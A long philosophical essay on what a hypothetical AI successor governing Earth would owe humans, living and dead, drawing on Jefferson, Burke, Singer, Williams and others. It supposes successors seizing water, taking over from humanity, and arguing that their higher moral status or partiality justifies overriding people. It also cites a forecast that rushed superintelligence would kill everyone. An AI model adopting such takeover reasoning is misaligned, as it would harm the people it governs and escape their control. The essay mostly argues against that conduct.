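Counting the wishes of the dead equally with ours would raise a practical problem because the dead far outnumber the living. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born and that nearly 7 percent of them are alive now. That leaves roughly 109 billion dead, a figure also given in the World Economic Forum's *This is how many humans have ever existed, according to researchers* (2022). The estimate is shaky. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce its methods and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC run from 1 million to 20 million. But even half as many dead would outnumber the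 living by almost seven to one.

With those numbers, the living would lose any vote on which most of the dead agreed. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that some 55 billion people had been born by the year 1, so people from before then would hold close to half of the votes of the dead. Many of the dead would have opposed things that most of us are glad of, such as racial equality and tolerance of homosexuality. Hanson's point about the ancient Greeks was that we don't live by our ancestors' values and don't regret it.

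If most of the 109 billion would have wanted humans to continue, their wishes could outweigh those of several million digital minds. Someone who hopes that a successor will revive humanity may find this argument appealing, but Rønnow-Rasmussen shows a problem with counting all desires equally. He asks us to choose between a world whose inhabitants have many of their desires for pleasant experiences satisfied and an uninhabited world that contains everything its dead inhabitants had wanted. If the dead wanted their things strongly enough, a theory that counts all desires equally ranks the uninhabited world higher. Such a theory could also require a successor to fill the valley with monuments and let everyone living there starve.

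Chan adds that the dead might even have a better claim than future people. The non-identity problem arises for future people but not for past ones, since nothing we do can change who lived. If we can wrong only particular people whose existence doesn't depend on our choice, we may be able to wrong many more past people than future people.

One response is to discount wishes as they age. If they lost 1 percent of their weight every year, the letter would keep about 13 percent of its force after two hundred years, and the Roman soldier's hope would now have almost none. This would keep the wishes of the dead from outweighing ours, but it's hard to see what justifies it. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers counting old wishes only when they don't conflict with present ones, and objects that if satisfying a desire is valuable in itself, its value can't depend on which other desires conflict with it.

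Bostrom draws a stranger objection from special relativity. Whether one event is earlier than another can depend on how fast an observer is moving. If past desires counted for less merely for being past, someone could weaken their obligations by travelling in a fast enough spaceship. This objection applies only to desires so distant that light from them has not yet arrived. All observers who could already have received light from the writing of the letter agree that it is in the past, but they may disagree about how long ago it was written. A successor that travelled at close to the speed of light might return to the valley five years older while two hundred years had passed there, so an annual discount would have to specify whose years to use.

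Bostrom himself gives past and present desires equal weight. He imagines that Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and that long afterwards you have to paint a wall. Alice wanted it yellow all her life. Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If each minute of desire counts as one unit, yellow gets 120 and blue and green get 60 each, so you should paint the wall yellow.

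He counts these minutes in subjective time, so a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain builds up moral weight a thousand times faster. If each of the 109 billion dead spent thirty years of their life wanting humanity to continue, their wanting adds up to about 3.3 trillion years. Four million digital minds that disagreed with them, running at a thousand times human speed, would accumulate 4 billion years of wanting every calendar year and outweigh the dead in about 820 years.

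Even that may count the wishes of the dead too heavily. Bostrom doubts that latent desires, which we have without thinking about them, deserve any weight, and few people can have spent more than a few hours of their lives consciously wishing for the species to survive.

Restricting each person's say to matters that concern their own life would solve most of the problem. The farmer could have a claim about her grave, and the Roman soldier about his, but neither would get a vote on how the successor governs. Their claims would be about different things, so they wouldn't add up to anything overwhelming. Conflicts would remain where many graves are in one place. Chan recalls that by the late 1700s the cemeteries of Paris were overflowing onto the property of the living, and the city moved the bones to an ossuary that tourists now visit. The dead would presumably have hated this, and the living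 clearly benefited. Boonin suggests weighing such claims by the strength of the desires behind them, which Chan finds a little too quick for the hardest cases.

This solution gives the wish for humanity to continue no weight unless it is part of somebody's life's work. That may be too strict. It seems wrong for the successor to throw the letter away unread on the grounds that its contents were none of the signers' business.

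Perhaps we owe the dead respect, and the amount we owe doesn't grow with their number. A town that observes a minute's silence for one dead firefighter doesn't observe ten minutes for ten. The successor could respect all forty thousand signatories at once by reading the letter, taking its reasons seriously, telling the truth about the people who wrote it, and granting what they asked if it could do so without giving up much.

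A wish that nearly everyone shared seems to deserve more attention than a wish held by one person, but numbers can matter without the wishes being added together. A widely shared wish is less likely to rest on one person's confusion, and it shows the successor what the community as a whole valued. Of the three responses, this one fits best with how people treat the dead, but it is vague about what counts as a modest cost.

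### Jefferson, Madison and Burke

Jefferson gave the dispute a sharper form in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), written in Paris at the start of the French Revolution. He asks whether one generation has a right to bind another, and starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. The dead, he says, have neither powers nor rights over the earth.

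He then works out how long a law can last. From the naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculates that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. He concludes that a nation can't validly contract a debt that runs for longer, and that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time. He imagines that Louis XV's generation borrowed money from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", leaving all the interest to people who came later, and says those people would owe nothing. He writes that by the law of nature, one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another.

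A successor could use Jefferson's argument in its own favor. By that argument, any law that humans had written to control it would lapse after 19 years, and reviving humanity would be what Jefferson calls a question of generosity and not of right.

But the principle gives the successor less than it might like. While the forty thousand are alive, the earth belongs to them as much as to anyone. If 39,000 of them vote to let the successor govern forever, their children can take the government back, because on Jefferson's view nobody can vote on the children's behalf. His argument also doesn't release the successor from its promise about the graveyard, because it frees people from debts that somebody else contracted, and the successor made this promise itself. Jefferson's 19 years are the time it takes for most of the people who agreed to something to die, so the promise wouldn't expire if the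 successor doesn't die.

Madison was not convinced. In his reply, which the University of Chicago Press reprints, he worries that a government that had to be renewed so often would lose the respect that age brings and would encourage factions. He also argues that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they are entitled to it only in its natural state. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his further argument that improvements made by the dead are a charge on the living who benefit from them, which the living can satisfy only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to those improvements.

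On Madison's view, the successor would owe humans a great deal, because it benefits from more improvements than anyone and humans built it, or at least its ancestors. But it could answer, like Salt's pig, that it never agreed to any terms, and if that answer works for the pig, it works here too. Madison's argument is stronger for the dam, which humans also built and which the successor chose to go on using. Even so, a fair return for the dam would hardly include permanent control of the valley.

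Edmund Burke defended the claims of the dead in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, and called the living its "temporary possessors and life-renters". Jefferson's idea of usufruct also treats the living as tenants, but the two men disagreed about whether earlier generations can bind later ones.

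For Burke, letting humanity die out would be worse than disobeying an instruction, because it would end the partnership. It's less clear whether a successor would belong to that partnership. If it inherited human culture, as Hanson expects, it may be one of the heirs, and it could claim that the partnership continues in its digital minds. The signers of the letter would probably reply that they didn't have such partners in mind. Burke's picture doesn't settle who is right. Another problem is that the dead can't speak for themselves, so anyone who claims to speak for them can attribute any wish to them. A successor could invoke the dead to defend itself, as Burke did to defend the French monarchy and church.

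*Intergenerational Justice*, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a more modest descendant of Burke's idea. On this view, people must respect the highly valuable goods that their predecessors left them, and so must not willfully destroy them. They owe this to both past and present people, though no future person has a matching right. This would give the successor a reason not to destroy the vault, but wouldn't require it to open the vault and start raising children.

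### Duties that outlive the people they are owed to

Lukas Meyer tries to explain how we can owe something to the dead without supposing that they still have rights or interests, or that we can harm them. His example, given in an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is a man called Alfred Nobel who has an accident while hiking in remote mountains with his friend Barbara. Nobel has always meant to leave his fortune for a science prize but never put it in his will. Before he dies, Barbara promises to see that it happens, and nobody else hears her.

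Meyer thinks that while Nobel was alive, he had a right to have Barbara keep her promise. The right ended when he died, but some of the reasons for it remain and can still support her duty. One is that she gave him her word. Others are more general, such as the value to everyone of being able to trust promises. Meyer calls this a surviving duty. Barbara can have it even if breaking the promise wouldn't affect the past or make Nobel worse off at any time.

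Some philosophers hold that a person has a right only if she can enforce or waive it, which the dead can't do. Meyer's view is compatible with this, because Nobel could have released Barbara at any time before he died. But after his death nobody can release her, so she may remain bound by a promise he would have released her from.

The general reasons may also be weaker for a successor. If no humans are left and it runs no minds that need to trust one another, breaking its promise about the graveyard won't damage any practice of promising. Its only reason to keep the promise is then the particular one, that it gave the townspeople its word. I think this is still a reason. Barbara would wrong Nobel by keeping the money even if she were the last person on Earth.

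Changed circumstances can also weaken old claims. The same entry discusses Jeremy Waldron's example of a group that wrongly starts using another group's waterhole. An ecological disaster then leaves both groups in desperate need, and the intruders become entitled to share the water. A successor might make a similar argument about the graveyard if a drought threatened the minds it was already running and raising the dam was the only way to save them. But Waldron's case depends on a need that nobody chose. The hundred thousand minds that the successor wants to power don't exist yet, and it can't justify raising the dam by a need it would create itself.

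So the graveyard should stay dry, because the townspeople's wish was about their own remains, the successor promised to respect it, and keeping the promise takes nothing from anyone who exists. A total utilitarian would still put the hundred thousand happy lives first, but that reasoning would also justify breaking almost any promise to the living.

The letter is a weaker case. The successor never agreed to it, and most of the signers had no personal stake in the outcome. Respect for the signers seems to require the successor to keep the cells cold, which takes few resources, and to consider the request honestly. Whether it should go further depends mostly on how the children's lives would go. They would grow up without human parents, in a world that other minds had arranged for themselves. If their lives would be miserable, no wish of the dead could justify creating them. If they would live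 well, the letter is a reason to create them rather than equally happy digital minds, and perhaps rather than slightly happier ones.

A promise would make this reason much stronger. Suppose the last few generations agreed to have hardly any children because the successor promised to raise new ones from the vault when there was more room. They gave up families of their own, and the successor got the river without a fight. If it then left the vault shut, it would have cheated them, and it would owe them those children as soon as it could give the children a decent life.

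## Whether favouring one's own species is a prejudice

The people who signed the letter asked for human children, although the same power could run other minds that would be just as happy. A successor might call that preference a bias. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favor of one's own race, and Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of a similar bias during an argument about AI.

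In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recalls an argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if we let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

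Other accounts differ. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. Musk gave his own version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his claim that OpenAI exists because Page insulted him in this way. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

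Tegmark reports no such remark. His account is probably the safer one, since he published it nine years earlier and had no lawsuit to win, though he shares many of Musk's worries about AI. (A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but that tells us nothing about what Page said at a party.)

The accounts also disagree about what the insult "speciesist" meant. In Tegmark's account, a speciesist thinks digital minds are inferior. Musk testified that Page called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk could care more about humans without thinking digital minds are inferior, just as a mother can care more about her own children than about her neighbor's without thinking her neighbor's children are inferior.

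Peter Singer, who made the word famous in *Animal Liberation*, defines speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" toward the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He doesn't think we must treat all species alike, since a pig has no use for a vote. He objects to giving the same amount of pain less weight because a pig feels it. Much of his case rests on what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases:

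1. If human interests count for more than those of animals, something about humans must explain why.
2. If the explanation is a capacity such as reason or language, some humans, including newborns and people with advanced dementia, have less of it than some animals do.
3. Hardly anyone thinks that the interests of these humans count for less.
4. So either we are relying on species alone, or we should treat many animals much better.

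Singer thinks that favouring a being for its species alone is no better than favouring it for its race. The argument is even more awkward for humans when the successor is a digital mind, because it may reason and plan better than any of us. If it is also conscious, it's hard to name a capacity that would put even typical adults ahead of it.

But the charge of speciesism does not support the irrelevance claim. If species makes no difference to how much thirst matters, a successor that ignored the townspeople's thirst because they were human would also be speciesist.

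### Williams and the invaders

In "The Human Prejudice", a 2002 lecture published after his death, Bernard Williams argued that favouring humans need not be a prejudice. Grau (2016) defends his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?* against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu.

Williams starts from the claim that the universe has no point of view. Christians could once believe that humans mattered most in the scheme of things because God had chosen to become one. If no such cosmic point of view exists, humans are neither important nor unimportant in cosmic terms. Firefighters who go to great lengths to rescue someone from a burning building needn't believe that humans are more important than everything else in existence. Williams thinks humans are simply more important *to us*, and he finds this unsurprising.

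This is also awkward for some advocates of succession. Sutton spoke of humans "holding the universe back", which implies that the universe has goals. Landymore points out that people who call humanity an expendable stepping stone still give it an important role in the cosmos. Sutton could answer that a universe with more happiness is better even if the universe has no goals. Williams would then ask why happiness should matter apart from anyone's point of view, which would return them to the dispute about whether reasons exist independently of what anyone wants.

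The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the good objection that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. A woman who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as her own is still judging as a human. The notes add that loyalty to a group isn't automatically acceptable, so we still have to ask which loyalties are.

Williams tries to distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism. Racists who are asked to justify themselves usually make false claims about intelligence or character, while "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Savulescu replies that racists could drop those claims and treat "he's white" as a reason in the same way. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes do work, not how they might. But Savulescu seems right that a preference doesn't become respectable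 just because people stop defending it with false claims.

According to The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), Williams also argued that oppressed human groups eventually speak up for themselves, while animals never will. Whatever this difference shows about animals, it doesn't justify humans favouring themselves over digital minds, or the successor favouring itself over the people in the valley, since both digital minds and people could ask for an explanation.

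Near the end of the lecture, Williams imagines aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us. Some humans might find the aliens' arguments convincing and want to help. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these humans is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compares the people who resist to an ethnic group defending its way of life against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have produced much lying and violence, but he thinks they could also give a life much of its character.

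Singer answers that we should be on the side that does what is right. If a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should overcome our tribal instincts and agree. He adds that it is far-fetched to imagine a judge ever finding this.

Savulescu's reply, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", is less definite. He thinks we have duties to radically enhanced beings and might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. But if such beings came to kill us for the sake of a better world, he thinks we could rationally resist out of self-interest, even if morality required us to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether an impartial *moral* theory could justify resistance. The objection seems fair, since self-interest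 would also justify a guilty man in resisting arrest, and the people in the valley presumably think they have a better case than he does.

Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary to care about, since it depends only on chromosomes and who can interbreed with whom. If we discovered that half of the people we know were made of silicon, most of us would go on treating them as before. Grau answers that "human" in its everyday sense means "one of us" and never depended on chromosomes, so the silicon people would be human. That is a good answer, but it makes it much easier to count as human. If silicon people can be human because we have lived with them, digital minds that had lived in the valley for three generations might qualify too.

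Williams's doubts about impartiality apply least well to a successor. Some philosophers model moral judgment on an ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that, if we take this figure seriously, its experience would be an unendurable nightmare and it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also feel all the happiness. Grau replies that nobody sane could bear that much suffering, whatever happiness came with it. Grau may be right about anyone who resembles us, but a successor might be able to consider every creature's pain without breaking down, so Williams's argument gives it no excuse for caring only about its own kind.

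### Higher moral status

Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and he accepts that this would give smarter people a stronger right to live. On this view, a successor might have a far stronger right to live than any human.

The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) explains that a being's moral status rises only when we owe it a new type of consideration. If engineers altered some mice so that compassion required treating them differently, we would still owe them the same compassion we owe other mice, so their status would not change. Chimpanzees given the rationality and autonomy of adult humans would gain new rights, so their status would rise. A successor's advantages could be of either sort. For example, a mind that expected to live for ten thousand years would lose more by dying than a human would, which would give it a larger interest in living but not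 a higher status.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could have higher moral status than a person. He thinks personhood is a threshold that anyone who can act on reasons and answer for what they do has crossed, and that nobody gets extra status for going further. Voting works like this in most countries, where a professor of politics gets one vote like everyone else. Speaking of Research, which defends experiments on animals, uses a similar idea to argue that morally advanced aliens would not experiment on humans, because all moral agents are equals.

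The threshold explains why clever people don't have more of a right to live than other people, which Savulescu's view can't. But it is suspicious that the highest threshold should be one we happen to have crossed. As McMahan has pointed out, if the difference between a mouse's mind and ours affects moral status, it's hard to see why an equally large difference above us couldn't. Nicholas Agar argues by induction that since there are levels of status below ours, there could well be one above it. The induction is weak, because a series of levels usually has a highest one. Still, a mouse couldn't have understood what would give a person higher status, and we may be equally unable to understand what would give another being higher status than ours.

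Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's reply fails and offers a different one. He accepts that the existence of beings with higher moral status might make it permissible to harm ordinary humans in more circumstances. But protection against harm need not be worse distributed overall, he argues, because the new beings would be very well protected. This is little comfort to the farmer, who would be less safe while the added protection went to others.

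Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only when it would save at least a million others. If saving one successor counts for as much as saving a hundred people, then saving 10,000 successors would be enough. The farmer's status hasn't changed, but she is less safe because it now takes fewer beings to override her protection. That would be a real loss to her, though she would still have a lot of protection. The successor still wouldn't be justified in taking her water to run new minds, because creating them doesn't save anyone.

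Even if each of a successor's interests counted a hundred times as much as a similar human interest, it would be wrong for the successor to let a human die to spare itself an inconvenience, as long as the death was more than a hundred times worse than the inconvenience. Human interests would always lose only if even a successor's most trivial interest outweighed every human interest. Few people believe anything like that even about dogs. Most of us rank dogs below humans but still think it is wrong to burn one for fun. And even if human interests always lost, they would still give the successor a reason to respect them whenever none of its own interests were at stake. Higher status therefore supports the claim that successors' interests can outweigh ours, but not the claim that ours give them no reason at all.

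The comparison with animals is not reassuring in practice, however. People who agree that animal suffering matters have built factory farms anyway.

Agar concludes that we shouldn't create beings with higher status. He describes them as especially needy because their needs would take precedence over ours, and we can avoid having to meet those needs by not creating them. This resembles Frick's advice not to make a promise that will be hard to keep. Agar's conclusion seems sensible for humans who still have the choice, but it gives the people in the valley no argument to offer a successor that already exists.

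Agar also worries that such beings would probably conclude that they had higher status, and that we would have good reason to defer to their superior moral knowledge. But people who know more than we do can still have a conflict of interest. A patient who trusts her surgeon's judgment about most things may still want a second opinion if he recommends that she donate a kidney to him.

### Preferring one's own kind

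In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not kill or sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't try to prove that humans are worth more than machines, and she concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she thinks successionists are wrong to deny that a preference for one's own kind counts at all.

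She accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ancestors evolved into us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and good, then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas might run the planet well, but the chimpanzees would have had no reason to want the takeover.

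Panickssery says that biology hardwired the preference into her. A commenter on her post replies that biology also gave him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. This is a good reply, for the same reason that Hanson's appeal to natural selection failed.

The comparison with family gives the farmer a better argument, because relationships seem to create reasons to favour someone. She owes her daughter things that she doesn't owe other children, partly because of the years they have spent together. But she has no such history with most of the world's eight billion people. If a digital mind has taught her daughter for ten years, she may know it much better than she knows anyone in the next valley. Relationships therefore give her stronger reasons to favour particular people and communities than to favour the species.

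Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, would accept a nonhuman future on certain conditions. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) begins with the quarrel between Page and Musk and lists what he hopes people like Page are thinking about:

- **Consciousness.** Losing it forever might be a total loss, and intelligence may not require it.
- **Individuality.** He would rather hand over to many distinct individuals than to one hive mind.
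- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Any ambitious AI will need some physics, but it might have no use for music.

He doesn't expect humans to escape the problem by merging with AI. He notes that for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but that now the human adds nothing.

Even if a successor met all these conditions, Alexander would still object to it replacing us by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would want humans to win. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that basic rights to life, liberty and property take priority over questions about which species is better,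 and he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

Objecting to being murdered answers the charge of speciesism better than preferring one's own kind does, because the objection shows no favouritism to any group. The same person can object just as strongly when humans murder digital minds. But a successor could respect the right against being killed, along with all the rights Alexander describes, and still make the important decisions.

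Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, also deny that we must choose between humans and other minds. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they expect a rushed one to kill us and then fill the galaxies with something worthless, perhaps without being conscious itself. They think it would probably also destroy any alien civilizations it reached. In their view, backing off protects the children alive today and gives the long-term future its best chance.

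Their argument is persuasive if the forecast is right, but it covers the human decision about whether to build a successor, not the case where a successor turns out well. If the minds the successor wants to run would be conscious and happy, their interests could conflict with the farmer's after all. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably side with the farmer, because they say that killing everyone would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right, but the forecast alone wouldn't justify that choice.

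### When the successor is partial too

Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it depends on who the agent is. The farmer has an agent-relative reason to feed her daughter before other people's children, and the neighbors have the same kind of reason to feed theirs. If belonging to a species gives humans such a reason to favor humans, belonging to their own kind should give successors a reason to favor successors. Panickssery acknowledges this in a comment, writing that it would be weird to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own.

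When both sides favour their own kind, the weaker side can end up worse off than if both were impartial. Suppose that if the successor diverted the river, the people in the valley would lose 100 units of welfare and existing digital minds would gain 60. Counted impartially, the humans should keep their water. But if each side multiplies its own kind's interests by five, the humans compare a loss of 500 with a gain of 60 and decide to resist, while the successor compares a gain of 300 with a loss of 100 and decides to take the water. With that multiplier and the same human loss, each side will favour itself whenever the digital minds stand to gain between 20 and 500 units, and the stronger side will get its way. If the successor is stronger, the humans lose water they would have kept had both sides been impartial.

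It's not obvious that the successor should respect the humans' partiality, at least in the way they want. If two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can hold only one, each may be entitled to try for it, but neither has to let go because the other wants to live. Loyalty to one's own side may likewise permit the people in the valley to resist without giving the successor any duty to stop. A human collaborator can learn from Williams's question where his loyalties should lie, but a successor that heard it would simply answer that it was on the other side.

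The permission still matters, because a successor that favors its own kind can't consistently condemn humans for favoring theirs or punish their loyalty as a crime. People's attachments can also matter to someone who doesn't share them. A stranger with no special reason to love the farmer's daughter can still see that losing her would be terrible for the farmer, which gives him a reason to be careful on the road. Similarly, the townspeople's love for one another makes losing their community worse for them, and an impartial successor would take that into account.

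Panickssery hopes that people's interests will align on a *right* to prefer their own families or their own species. Successors might share that interest if they had attachments of their own. One way to honor such a right would be to divide the universe, as in Bostrom's preserve. A commenter on her post suggests giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light-years and leaving the rest to those with stranger ambitions. Another replies that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a chance at utopia.

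Limits on partiality do more to protect humans from a successor than partiality itself does. A father may spend his savings on his own child's medicine even when a stranger's child needs it more, but he may not steal the stranger's medicine, let alone kill the stranger for an organ his child needs. Most people think these limits hold however much he loves his child. If the same limits bind a successor, it may give its spare computing power to its own kind before helping humans, but it may not kill humans to get more.

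The limits also restrict humans. The townspeople may decline to create digital minds and may defend themselves against an attack, but they may not torture digital minds with moral standing, or permanently switch off innocent ones to save on electricity, just because those minds aren't human. Anyone who objects to the successor treating humans as raw material would have to accept these restrictions.

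It is harder to say who is taking what from whom. If the river belongs to the town, diverting it is like stealing the medicine. But a successor could say that the humans only got there first, and that being first can't entitle them to everything forever. This argument is reasonable for the planet as a whole but much less so for water that people need to stay alive, and it can't justify cutting them off without giving them another source. In a drought, existing humans and existing digital minds would have to share the water, like the two groups at Waldron's waterhole.

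People who govern face a stricter limit. A judge may leave all her money to her son, but she may not decide his lawsuit. A mayor may not send the town's only fire engine to his cousin's smaller fire. We allow people to be partial in their private lives partly because we expect officials not to be. A successor, by definition, decides what happens on Earth and beyond, so when it allocates a river's water, it acts more like the judge than like a parent. To have a parent's freedom to put its own kind first, it would have to give up the power to decide for everyone else. Humans govern for now, so the same limit would apply to them first, as soon as they create digital minds whose interests count.

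## The wish that humanity continue

The people in the valley may have asked for human children out of loyalty to their own kind. They may also have thought that humanity was worth continuing, in which case they were asking more of a successor. If someone prefers coffee to tea, she has a reason to order coffee and a considerate host has a reason to make it for her, but nobody else needs to care. Someone who thinks a cathedral is worth saving, by contrast, believes that other people have a reason to save it too, even if they don't like it.

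We can test which kind of wish this is by asking whether people who have it would take a pill to remove it. A coffee drinker who moved to a country without coffee might gladly take a pill to stop wanting it. Few of the letter's signers would have taken a pill to stop minding whether humanity died out, because the pill wouldn't keep humanity from dying out. They evidently didn't regard their wish as a mere taste, but refusing the pill doesn't show they were right, since a man who wants no foreigners on his street would probably refuse it too.

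### Living without a future

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to suppose that we will live a normal life span but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after us. He thinks most of us would be dismayed, even though we wouldn't be there to see it, and few of us would try to calculate whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all cruelty. This suggests that we care about more than our own experiences and about more than getting the best consequences.

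Part of the dismay would be for the people we love, who would die early. To remove that part, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live to a normal age, but the last generation is growing old. James describes widespread apathy so severe that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex.

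Scheffler finds something like this reaction plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Cancer research is one example, since it may take generations and mostly benefits people not yet born. Reforming a government or keeping up a tradition would also seem less worthwhile, and so might writing for an audience that would soon disappear. Scheffler is less sure about good meals and novels, but suspects that even these depend on our seeing our lives as part of a longer human history.

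Samuel Scheffler concludes that we are less selfish than we might think, because in some respects the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. But we would regard it as a catastrophe if nobody new were going to be born.

Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to go on. He thinks a generation raised to know it was the last would lack confidence in its activities from the start. He offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how he could. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought people would keep their interest in whatever they valued for its own sake. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios.

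Mark Johnston, reviewing Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, objected that Scheffler makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme. If each generation needs the next one to give its life value, the last generation's life lacks that value, and so, it seems, does the life of every generation before it. The objection works only if this loss of value passes back through every generation. But a doctor who cures a child today has done something worthwhile even if humanity ends in a million years.

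A modest version of the conjecture is hard to deny, because some projects clearly lose their point if nobody comes after us. This makes the wish for humanity to continue more serious than a taste for coffee, since much else that people care about depends on it. But it doesn't show that humanity's survival is valuable apart from its importance to those people. If a gambler bets his house on a horse, the race matters a great deal to him, but the horse's victory may have no other value.

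### Keeping what is valuable

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason to keep humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. If a museum could scrape off a good painting and reuse the canvas for a slightly better one, most of us would think it should leave the painting alone. Someone who would make the exchange seems to value only the amount of beauty in the museum, and not the painting.

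Cohen distinguishes this from the value something has for a particular person because of their history with it. His example is an eraser he had kept throughout his career and wouldn't have traded for a better one, though he didn't expect anyone else to treasure it. However, everyone has a reason to preserve the painting.

Cohen's conservatism, applied to humanity, has an advantage over presentism, which left out the human descendants in KEEP because they didn't exist yet. Humanity already exists and can't last without new members, so anyone with a reason to preserve it has some reason to want new people to exist. Shiller's plan to let humanity die out in comfort would destroy something valuable even if it harmed no one.

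This protection has limits, because Cohen accepted that we may give up a valuable thing if its replacement is good enough. Advocates of succession promise galaxies full of happy minds. But filling the galaxies doesn't require the valley, so the fair comparison is again with only the minds that the valley's river could support.

Johann Frick, who defended the procreation asymmetry, argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake. He compares this with the way we value a species, a language or a culture. We can want a language to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible. Similarly, we can have reason to make sure there are future people without having reason to maximize their number or total happiness.

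A successor could easily satisfy such a reason by maintaining a human population large enough to last. But Frick's argument is for preserving humanity, not any particular human. A successor could kill everyone in the valley, raise a new population from the frozen cells and claim that humanity had survived. To object, the townspeople would have to appeal to their right not to be killed. If humanity is valuable for its capacity for reason, morality and art, a successor with the same capacities might also have the same kind of value, and Frick's opponents could ask why both must exist. Cohen would answer that the existence of a second valuable thing does not justify destroying the first.

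James Lenman is more skeptical. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), he points out that humanity will die out eventually, so we can only affect when. From an impersonal, timeless perspective, he finds it hard to say why later would be better than sooner, at least if it doesn't matter how many people ever live. He rejects the idea that an earlier extinction would cut human history short, like a novel missing its last chapters, because he thinks history lacks the natural shape of a person's life, with its youth and old age.

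He doesn't conclude that we should be indifferent, because people have reasons to care about their own children and the work they hope others will finish, and to spare the last generation a miserable end. But only people living at a particular time have these reasons. Parents in every generation can have them, so there might always be a reason for humanity to continue a little longer, yet never a reason for it to last a million years rather than half a million.

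Lenman's challenge is harder for Frick than for Cohen, because if humanity is valuable in the way a language is, it's not obvious why ten thousand more years would add anything. Cohen can say that a reason to preserve something needn't be a reason to make it last as long as possible. We repair a cathedral because it is there and we value it, even though it will fall down one day.

### Artificial offspring

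Suppose Scheffler is right that we need others to live after us. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they don't have to be human:

1. The lives of those who come after us are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
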